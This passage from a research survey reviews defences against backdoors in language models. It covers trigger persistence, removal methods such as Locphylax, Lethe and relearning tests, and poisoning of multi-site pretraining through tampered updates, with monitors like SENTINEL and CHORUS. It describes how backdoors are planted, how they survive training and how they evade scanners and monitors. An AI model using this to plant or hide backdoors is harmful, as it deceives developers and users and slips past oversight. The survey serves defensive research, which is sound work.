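These backdoors can also survive some further training. After fine-tuning on an unrelated news task, a backdoor that revealed confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time. In a separate test, adding 100 clean examples of the trigger length to the poisoned training data reduced the exact-length version to 78%, but the version that responded to any sufficiently long input stayed at 95%. A broad trigger seems to withstand contradictory examples better, but it is much easier to find by testing long inputs.

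Testers can vary input length as they vary the date, by asking the same question with different amounts of ordinary background text and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. A trigger that requires an exact length is harder to find, but inputs a token or two longer or shorter often set off the backdoor as well, so testers may not need to try every length.

Testers with access to the model's code might not need longer text. A model assigns each token a position number, and the team found that spreading these numbers out had the same effect as lengthening the input. On inputs of 30–60 tokens, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 24% of the time, its normal rate. Doubling the spacing raised the rate to 82%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. A defender could run the same test on a suspect model and compare it with a clean one, since unusual spacing might also disturb a model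 that has no backdoor.

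## Can a backdoor be removed by defenders who do not know its trigger?

Defenders can often disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger, at least when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Researchers have tested fewer semantic and stylistic triggers, with less consistent results. Most tests also don't show whether the defence erased the backdoor or only suppressed it.

### Why knowing the trigger helps

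*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal by the model's behaviour. Let x be a prompt, τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger added, θ the backdoored model and θ′ the repaired one. The goal is

p_θ′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(y | x).

The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as the backdoored model responds to the same prompt without the trigger.

A defender who knows that "velmorine" makes a model answer in French can train the model on questions containing that word, paired with English answers. The model answers these questions in French at first, which gives training an error to correct. Ordinary safety fine-tuning never includes "velmorine", and the model already answers other English prompts in English, so it produces no such errors. In the earlier one-layer example, training on the trigger itself has an overlap of 1, so it can lower the trigger's score as far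 as the defender wants.

Some defenders can recover the trigger and then train against it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that write by gradually filling in masked text. After a scanner found the triggers, retraining on 512 clean prompts cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of normal answers. The paper also tests an attacker who tries to evade the scanner by training the trigger to change the model's initial predictions less. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%.

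That approach is less promising for semantic triggers, which are harder to recover, so other defences try to do without the trigger altogether.

### When removing one backdoor removes others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests whether removing a known backdoor also weakens others in the same model. The study used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors in four classes:

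- switching to French or German
- making the text positive or negative
- printing one of two fixed sentences
- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

The team removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into about 1% of the passages and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. A control run on almost the same data, but without any triggers, had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the removals.

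Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, but not all of them. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left it nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average attack success rate was close to 100% after the team removed backdoors from other classes.

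The effect also held across training stages. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the team added the rest later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both. This is encouraging for defenders who suspect that someone poisoned the pretraining data, although the two language backdoors had very similar payloads.

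To explain the pattern, the team measured how far each removal moved the model's activations on prompts containing a given trigger. For each attention head and MLP layer, they calculated

d = 1 − cos(h_before, h_after),

where h_before and h_after are the activations before and after the removal. They then compared two removals by adding up the differences between their values of d. Suppose that removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. If removing the German one moves them by 0.28, 0.12 and 0.02, the distance between the two removals is 0.04. If removing a fixed sentence moves them by 0.05, 0.01 and 0.20, the distance is 0.52.

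The attack success rate (ASR) tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. But the distance measures only how far activations move, not in which direction, so two removals could both have a small distance and still change the model differently. Defenders also can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because they would need prompts containing the trigger and, for comparison, a model from which the backdoor had already been removed.

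All eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words. The team acknowledges that the models may therefore have learned, in part, to ignore strange three-word strings. Ignoring such strings wouldn't help against a backdoor triggered by the topic of beekeeping, since a prompt on that topic can use only ordinary words.

In a small follow-up, the team replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. These two backdoors were not the most closely linked pair before the change, so the result doesn't show how much the trigger's form matters. The team did not test an attacker who anticipated the defence, but they warn that such an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

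Removing the backdoors did little harm to general ability. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 70.0% when the team planted the backdoors, and was between 69.5% and 69.8% after each removal. The team attributes the initial drop to the extra training on web text. Defenders who planted their own backdoors in a finished model might see a similar drop.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

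Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, turned this idea into a defence called Locphylax. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on two new triggers, both paired with the same harmless reply. An additional loss makes the two triggers' final-layer activations more similar. The unknown trigger often starts to produce the harmless reply too. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when either planted trigger is present, in the hope of also removing the unknown backdoor.

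Lin and colleagues found that the activations for known and unknown triggers clustered together in the final layer. They attribute this to the new reply overwriting the old payload. The final layer's activations largely determine the next token, so we would expect triggers that produce the same reply to have similar activations there. The clustering may be a result of the overwriting rather than what makes it possible.

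Their main tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The payload added a harmless word before the model's verdict on a film review. The table gives the average ASR across the models:

| Trigger | Before defence | After clean fine-tuning | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 92% | 55% | 5% |
| Short phrase | 99% | 69% | 3% |
| Paragraph | 98% | 97% | 5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked worst on the paragraph-long trigger, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that long triggers resist realignment better. Locphylax worked about equally well on all three triggers. The short phrase stated a year, so the method also worked on a simple temporal trigger, but this doesn't show whether it would work on a trigger that the model has to infer from news.

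Locphylax did worse against a stylistic trigger based on sentence structure. In the Llama model, the backdoor still worked 23% of the time after the defence, compared with 41% after a competing method that intervenes when the model is used, without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues don't give the success rate before either defence, so we can't calculate persistence. This test also used harmful requests instead of film reviews, so the weaker result may not be due to the trigger.

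General ability barely changed. Average MMLU scores rose from 63.4% to 63.7%, and average accuracy on film reviews increased slightly in all three models.

Lin and colleagues also tested Locphylax against an adaptive attack, in which the model first refuses a harmful request and then complies. Locphylax reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in both models tested. But the attack only delays the payload, and the test had 26 examples. In one of the models, two simpler defences also reduced the success rate to 0%. A harder test would use a backdoor trained to keep final-layer activations on triggered prompts close to those on normal prompts.

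*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests the same two steps on a wider range of triggers, including place names, network addresses, the language of the text and a formal, bureaucratic style. Planting the known backdoor was often enough to erase the original. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the newly planted response. Once the team had also removed the planted backdoor, the original's ASR was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

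These results suggest that the approach can also work on triggers other than fixed phrases. However, the team had trained the model to respond to triggers of the same type with the same recognition phrase, a short statement that it had noticed the trigger. That shared phrase may have helped the planted backdoor overwrite the original, and a real attacker's backdoor would be unlikely to share a phrase with the defender's.

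Backdoors were harder to overwrite when several were planted together. Planting another backdoor erased about 36% of the originals when a model had two to four, compared with 56% when it had one. Removing the new backdoor then brought 19 of the 21 originals tested below 5%. If the defender already knew one of the originals, removing it directly cleared 52 of 60 others. Success depends partly on which backdoor the defender knows, since the network-address trigger was the least useful starting point.

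### Diluting the backdoor

Lethe, the defence from Chen and colleagues, reduces the weight changes that create a backdoor. It applies when a defender has outsourced fine-tuning to an untrustworthy company but still has the original pretrained model. The defender fine-tunes the original on a small clean dataset, then merges the result with the suspect model.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Let θ₀ be the original weights, c the change that teaches the task and b the change that creates the backdoor. The suspect model is θ₀ + c + b, and the clean one is roughly θ₀ + c. Their average is

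θ₀ + c + b/2.

Averaging keeps the task at full strength but halves the backdoor's change. If the trigger gives the payload a score of 4 and the normal answer scores 3, halving the payload's score to 2 leaves the normal answer with the higher score. A modest change in the weights can therefore cause a large drop in attack success rate (ASR). Chen and colleagues use a curved form of averaging by default, but the principle is similar.

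Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of some of the prompt's keywords to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. On one composite attack in Llama 2, merging alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 13%, definitions alone reduced it to 98%, and using both reduced it to 3%.

Lethe lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for several types of trigger. For composite triggers made of words, the ASR fell to between 1% and 7% across three models and two classification tasks. For a backdoor triggered by one topic, it fell from 28–55% to 0–4%, and for one that required two topics, from 38–75% to 8–16%. More of the two-topic backdoor survived, as with ordinary fine-tuning, but the two attacks differ in more than the number of topics.

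Accuracy on clean tasks usually fell by less than three percentage points and sometimes improved. Exceptions included one chat model whose score for normal answers dropped from 93% to 79%.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against an attacker who anticipated merging and subtracted a clean model's weights from the backdoored model to counteract it. Lethe still reduced the composite attack's success rate to 9–15% across five models. This was higher than the 1–4% measured without the subtraction in the three models for which both results are available.

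Lethe would probably fail against a backdoor planted during pretraining, because θ₀ and any "clean" model the defender trains from it would both contain the backdoor. Averaging the two would leave the backdoor close to full strength.

### Training against disturbed activations

Targeted latent adversarial training imitates the effect of a trigger inside the model. During training, the defender looks for a disturbance δ to the activations that makes a harmful response more likely, then updates the weights θ so that the model prefers a safe response anyway. In simplified form, the training solves

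min over θ of [max over δ of L(safe response | x, δ)], with the size of δ limited.

L is low when the model strongly prefers the safe response. The defender only needs to find internal disturbances similar enough to those the trigger causes, not the trigger's words. CROW also disturbs a model internally, but it needs no example of harmful behaviour.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested latent adversarial training on five models that gave harmful answers when the prompt contained certain keywords. The defender didn't know the keywords and had only a general idea of the payload, so the team used harmful text from a separate dataset. The method was highly successful in all five, and the team found no substantial evidence that it harmed performance on prompts without the trigger.

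The backdoors came from earlier research, so they weren't designed to resist this defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues succeeded with similar training, which extends the evidence from keywords to varied paraphrases. Both sets of experiments involved harmful answers, but a defender who wasn't expecting a switch to French might never look for disturbances that produce one.

### Has the backdoor gone?

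The table compares what researchers have tested for each method:

| Method | Trigger families tested | Attacker who anticipated the defence | Evidence that the backdoor is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one known backdoor | Three-word phrases, one emoji trigger | Not tested | ASR and size of activation changes |
| Locphylax | Words, phrases, paragraphs, one sentence structure | Only a delayed payload | ASR only |
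| Planting and removal in agents | Places, network addresses, languages, formal style | Not tested | ASR, with traces of the trigger still visible inside one model |
| Lethe | Fixed, composite and semantic | Tested on one composite attack | ASR only |
| Latent adversarial training | Keywords, and paraphrases in a separate study | Not tested | Behaviour only |

The agent experiments show that a low ASR doesn't prove a backdoor has been removed. When the researchers trained one model to mention the planted trigger but refuse the malicious action, it almost never took the action but still recognised the trigger every time. Another model behaved normally after the defence, but words related to the original trigger were still among the top ten that its middle layers were making more likely. This is only one example, but it suggests that training can disconnect a trigger from its payload without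 erasing the model's ability to recognise it.

A more direct test measures how quickly the model relearns the backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran this test on backdoors in adapters, small sets of added weights that people download to customise a model. They first removed the direction in which the adapter's output changed most when they added text to a prompt. They didn't need the real trigger, because polite endings such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 60.4% to 0%.

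Much of the backdoor evidently survived repair, because one pass of training on five poisoned examples brought the repaired adapter's attack success rate (ASR) back to between 92% and 100% for the standard repair methods. The average loss during that pass was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for a new adapter learning the same backdoor from scratch. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 67% and 10% for the payload's tokens.

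The comparison with a new adapter is essential because that adapter, which started without the backdoor, had an attack success rate of 0% after one pass but 100% after two. Someone who tested only after two passes would have found the backdoor in every model.

Fu and Gao's improved method removes more directions at once and works on both the input and output sides of the adapter. It brought the ASR after one pass close to 0% for all five trigger families they tested, including a sentence structure and a composite of two concepts. Adding a step that strengthens the model's normal behaviour reduced the ASR after two passes to about 43%. This is lower than for a new adapter, so the method made the model more resistant to poisoning as well as removing the backdoor. The relearning results for this method come from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the backdoors were confined to adapters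 that a defender could delete. A backdoor spread through a pretrained model's weights may be much harder to isolate.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that takes images and text. After defences that prune suspicious parts of the model, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a defence that removes whole directions from the weights. But the comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show how close this defence came to complete removal.

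Defenders who don't know the trigger can't run a relearning test on the original backdoor, because the test requires examples of it. They can still plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the defence without using the planted trigger, and compare how quickly the repaired copy and a clean model learn the planted backdoor. If the repaired copy learns it faster, an attacker who can still contribute training data may need only a few more examples to restore a suppressed backdoor.

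## What follows if updates are tampered with during multi-site pretraining?

A site that tampers with its updates could give the shared model a backdoor that inspecting the dataset would not reveal. Researchers have shown this in fine-tuning, but there is less evidence from pretraining. Researchers have tested the two main defences, SENTINEL and CHORUS, against only one kind of trigger in total.

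### What the sites exchange

In data-parallel training, all M sites start a round with the same weights θ. After training, each sends its change Δ, and the system averages the changes:

θ(new) = θ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.

Some systems exchange updates after every training step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) had separate groups of machines exchange each part of the model only once every 24 steps, which needs far less bandwidth. The models they pretrained this way, with up to 9 billion parameters, performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

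In pipeline-parallel training, each site holds a different block of layers, so neighbouring sites have no shared weights to average. Each site sends its activations to the next block, receives gradients for them in return, uses these to adjust its own layers, and sends gradients back to the previous block. Large runs often combine the two methods by keeping several copies of each block.

### Why the dataset may look clean

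Unlike someone who publishes poisoned documents, a site that alters its updates controls when the poisoning happens during training and may leave nothing in the corpus for a developer to find. Souly and colleagues' figure of about 250 documents has no direct equivalent here, because the attacker's effort depends on how many updates they alter and by how much.

The attacker does need a place inside the training run, and the change must survive averaging, further pretraining and all of post-training. Averaging may be a weaker obstacle than it looks. Suppose one of eight sites raises a trigger's payload score by 0.8 in every round, while the others do nothing to it. Averaging reduces the gain to 0.1, but the gain recurs. If clean training removes a fraction r of the score each round, the score levels off at

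0.1 ÷ r.

The score approaches 10 when r is 1% and 2 when r is 5%. If the payload needs a score above 3 to beat the normal answer, the backdoor eventually works at 1% but never at 5%.

The choice of trigger could affect r. By the gradient-overlap argument, training at the seven honest sites should weaken a backdoor triggered by beekeeping faster than one triggered by "velmorine", provided the ordinary passages about bees at those sites contradict the payload.

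Continued pretraining on clean data weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor only slowly, and a site that kept tampering until pretraining ended would avoid even that weakening. Post-training would then be the main obstacle to the backdoor's survival.

### What one compromised stage achieved

In April 2026, Ersoy and colleagues published a study of a compromised pipeline stage. The sites were fine-tuning a small Llama model on conversations about finance, and an attacker who controlled only one block of layers made the model answer 94% of unsafe prompts that contained a fixed trigger word.

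The backdoor doesn't account for all of those answers, because a model fine-tuned without an attacker also answered about 20% of unsafe prompts. The attack barely changed the validation loss (the model's average prediction error on held-out text), so a developer monitoring it would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on just over 60% of unsafe prompts, a persistence of about 64%. The safety data came from the same collection of harmful requests as the attacker's data, so it probably matched the payload more closely than a real developer's data would. But controlling one stage doesn't guarantee a lasting backdoor, since the version the team inserted differently did not survive.

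The study covers one small model and one trigger word, and the team tested no defence designed to catch tampering. It also concerns fine-tuning, where an attacker can obtain the starting model and prepare in advance. In pretraining from scratch, the weights change so much that early preparation might soon be useless, which could make the attack harder. Too few tests of triggers planted through pretraining updates have been published to know whether it does.

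### Checking the signals between stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, presented a defence for pipeline-parallel training in March 2026. It places trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages. A verifier keeps a moving average m of the activations h that all copies of a stage send:

m(new) = 0.9 m(old) + 0.1 × (average of the current h).

The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's activations are from m, such as the share of values with the opposite sign, and compares each distance with recent normal ones. Suppose the middle half of those normal distances lies between 0.20 and 0.24, with a median of 0.22. A common rule allows a deviation from the median of 1.5 times the width of that range, or 0.06, so the verifier would flag a distance of 0.28 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier during training to limit false alarms, and checks gradients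 in the same way. It bans workers for repeated violations, or immediately for an extreme one.

SENTINEL was tested while models trained from scratch on web text. In a 600-million-parameter model, where 37.5% of the workers at each stage were malicious and used a mix of attacks, it caught 87–92% of the malicious workers, and 82–92% of the workers it flagged were malicious. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained by 176 workers, it caught 69% of the malicious workers, and 95% of the workers it flagged were malicious.

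These attacks all aimed to disrupt training, for example by sending noise or outdated values. None involved a trigger, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that remain. SENTINEL also missed every worker that randomly flipped the signs of some gradient values, though this raised the final loss only from about 3.82 to between 3.94 and 3.99. The team argues that attacks too small to detect do little harm, and proves under simplified conditions that training still ends near a normal solution.

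That is reassuring about disruption but not about backdoors, since a backdoored model can be very close to a normal one by this standard. If a trigger appears in one passage in a million and raises the loss there by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. The final loss varied far more across SENTINEL's repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008. A stage that behaves normally without the trigger might also send normal-looking activations throughout training.

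SENTINEL further assumes that most copies of each stage are honest. If a system assigns workers to p stages at random, with d copies of each stage, the team proves that this holds with probability at least 1 − ε when the number of malicious workers is no more than

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

With 16 stages, 100 copies and ε at 5%, the limit is 528 of 1,600 workers. With eight copies, the formula gives a negative number and so provides no guarantee. A run shared by a few large sites may have even fewer copies of each stage. In the setting Ersoy and colleagues studied, only the attacker held the compromised block, so a verifier would have had no honest copy to compare it with.

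### Judging an update by its behaviour

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026) presents CHORUS, which tests what an update makes the model do. In the experiments, 16 sites fine-tuned adapters for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each site averaged its adapter with those of three neighbours, without a central server. One attacker trained on poisoned data to make the model refuse any request containing a fixed word.

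Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours came to refuse 48–63% of triggered requests on average, even though the honest sites had no poisoned examples. In one setting, the worst-affected site looked normal for about 12 rounds but was refusing 78% of triggered requests by the 24th. A backdoor can evidently spread before its payload appears, much as an output's score can rise before it exceeds the normal answer's.

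CHORUS lets the sites test an adapter before they merge it. In the refusal probe, a site gives the adapter a few example requests and answers, including a request that contains an arbitrary word and is answered with a refusal. The site then asks another question containing that word. A backdoored adapter is more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal. The sites reject an adapter if most of its recipients see refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

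The memory test looks for a refusal that the adapter has learned by heart. The sites collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing, then measure how much showing it a phrase y raises the probability of y:

gain = average of [log p(y | y shown) − log p(y | y not shown)], per token.

An adapter that has memorised y already gives y a high probability, so its gain is small. Each site divides the received adapter's gain by its own adapter's gain and rejects the received adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the received adapter's gain was −0.08 and the site's own was 1.07, a ratio of −0.07. In the main tests of this threshold, attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and honest sites' ratios were at least 0.110.

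With both tests, CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter in every round and kept the neighbours' average attack success rate (ASR) at or below 2.2%. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. In the main setting, the refusal probe alone missed about 10% of the attacker's adapters and the memory test alone missed about 8%. The main drawback was that training took three to four times as long.

### Can a check notice a trigger it never presents?

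CHORUS shows that a probe can detect a backdoored adapter without using the trigger, at least when the payload is refusal. None of the probe words was the attacker's trigger. Even with "the" as the probe word, the attacker's adapter refused 60% of prompts, compared with 7% for a clean one. When the sites held very different data, the rates were 30% and 0%. The probe therefore detects a general readiness to refuse.

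The probe counts refusals, so detecting a switch to French or compliance with harmful requests would need a different probe, and the defender would have to think of that payload first. The memory test works best when the payload is a fixed string. Slanted answers about a company could use different words each time, leaving the test little to recover.

Biswas and colleagues tested only a fixed-word trigger. A semantic trigger with the same refusal payload might also make the model more likely to refuse, but this is a guess. More precise triggers could be harder to detect. When the attacker trained an adapter to answer normally on requests containing the probe words, its refusal rate eventually fell to 0–17% at the three receiving sites, below the rejection threshold, though the memory test still detected it. The contrast examples that make composite triggers precise train similar behavior,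 so they might weaken the refusal probe too.

Other kinds of detection did worse. The team found no trace of the trigger in 586,120 characters of output from an adapter built to make leaks more likely, so scanning for leaked training examples may not work well on adapters. A classifier that uses only weights could identify an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters. When the attacker merged them as an honest site would, the classifier missed it in all 22 cases, even though the backdoor worked every time.

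### When malicious sites agree too well

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more types of trigger, using a central server that compares updates from ten sites. Updates from honest sites tend to point in different directions because their data differ, while sites planting the same backdoor send unusually similar updates. FedGraph links similar updates in a network and excludes sites with unusual positions in it.

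With up to four malicious sites, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. Trigger design made little difference in this test. Across five attacks, detection ranged from 92.5% for a multi-trigger attack to 100%, and it was 97.5% for a composite trigger. When the sites' data differed greatly, detection fell to 85% on average and to 56% for one attack.

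These results deserve limited weight because the models worked so badly. Their perplexity, which is lower for better language models, was about 353 with FedGraph and over 250,000 with plain averaging. FedGraph also relies on malicious sites resembling each other, so it might miss a lone attacker like the one in Ersoy and colleagues' study or in the main CHORUS tests.

### Signatures, spot checks and checkpoints

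This advice is mostly inference, because these studies don't test it against backdoors planted through pretraining updates. Sites should sign their updates, and the coordinator should log them. Signatures stop outsiders from impersonating a site and make tampering traceable, but a legitimate participant can still sign a malicious update. The log should include the token and step counts each group of machines reports, as well as the weights. A defender should check those counts too, because each group's influence depends on them in Douillard and colleagues' system.

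Their system also records the order of events so that developers can replay a run exactly. The team built this to cope with hardware failures, but a trusted machine could use similar records to recompute an update and compare the result. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that recomputing every update would catch every attack they considered but halve training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second.

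They reject random spot checks because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps. This objection is weaker for backdoors, since a defender who finds one later can return to an earlier version of the model. If a site tampers with 300 updates and the defender recomputes a random 1% of all updates, the chance of checking at least one altered update is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the site tampers with only ten, the chance is about 10%. The comparison must also allow for small rounding differences between chips, and an attacker might be able to hide a small change within that allowance.

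Recomputing updates catches a site that lies about its training, but not one that trains faithfully on poisoned data, because repeating the training on the same data would reproduce the malicious update. An auditor would also have to inspect the data, which may be impossible if the sites are working together because they can't share it. Behavioural tests are more useful in that case.

Defenders should keep checkpoints from well before any suspicious update. Subtracting a bad update may not undo its effects, because the honest sites have since continued training from the altered model. An earlier checkpoint can also serve as the clean reference model that some scanners need, although months of ordinary training since then may make the comparison harder.

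Developers should also test again after every stage of training, since some backdoors become visible or grow stronger only during post-training.

### Planting harmless backdoors

A developer can also plant harmless backdoors in a copy of the model, as the Gaperon developers did in theirs, and measure which ones survive. For a multi-site run, one site could introduce the backdoors through its updates during a closed rehearsal, and the copy would then go through the usual averaging, pretraining and post-training.

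All the backdoors should have the same payload, such as answering in French, and start with similar success rates and backdoor losses. Each also needs near-triggers to show how precisely the model has learned it:

| Trigger family | Harmless test trigger | Near-triggers that should get English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "velmorine" | "velmorin" and other made-up words |
| Semantic | Beekeeping, in many wordings | Questions about wasps or dairy farming |
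| Stylistic | A stiff formal letter | A polite but casual message |
| Composite | A formal letter about beekeeping | Either cue alone |
| Temporal, stated date | A date in 2031 | Dates in 2030 and 2032 |
| Temporal, inferred | News from after training | Unfamiliar events from the past |

Using a separate copy of the model for each trigger would prevent the backdoors from affecting one another. Planting the same backdoors through documents in further copies would help show whether the trigger or the method of planting it made the difference. The people running the defences shouldn't know the triggers, so someone else could send 300 triggered prompts to every copy after each stage. If a copy answers none of them in French, we can be 95% confident that its true attack success rate (ASR) on such prompts is below 1%.

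The choice of payload still affects the result, since ordinary safety data rarely discourages French answers. The developer could repeat the rehearsal with post-training examples that discourage them, like the ones Souly and colleagues used against German. The two runs would roughly show how well each trigger survives when post-training discourages the payload and when it doesn't. Real attackers may design longer-lasting backdoors, so the rehearsal can expose weaknesses in the pipeline but can't prove that the pipeline is safe.
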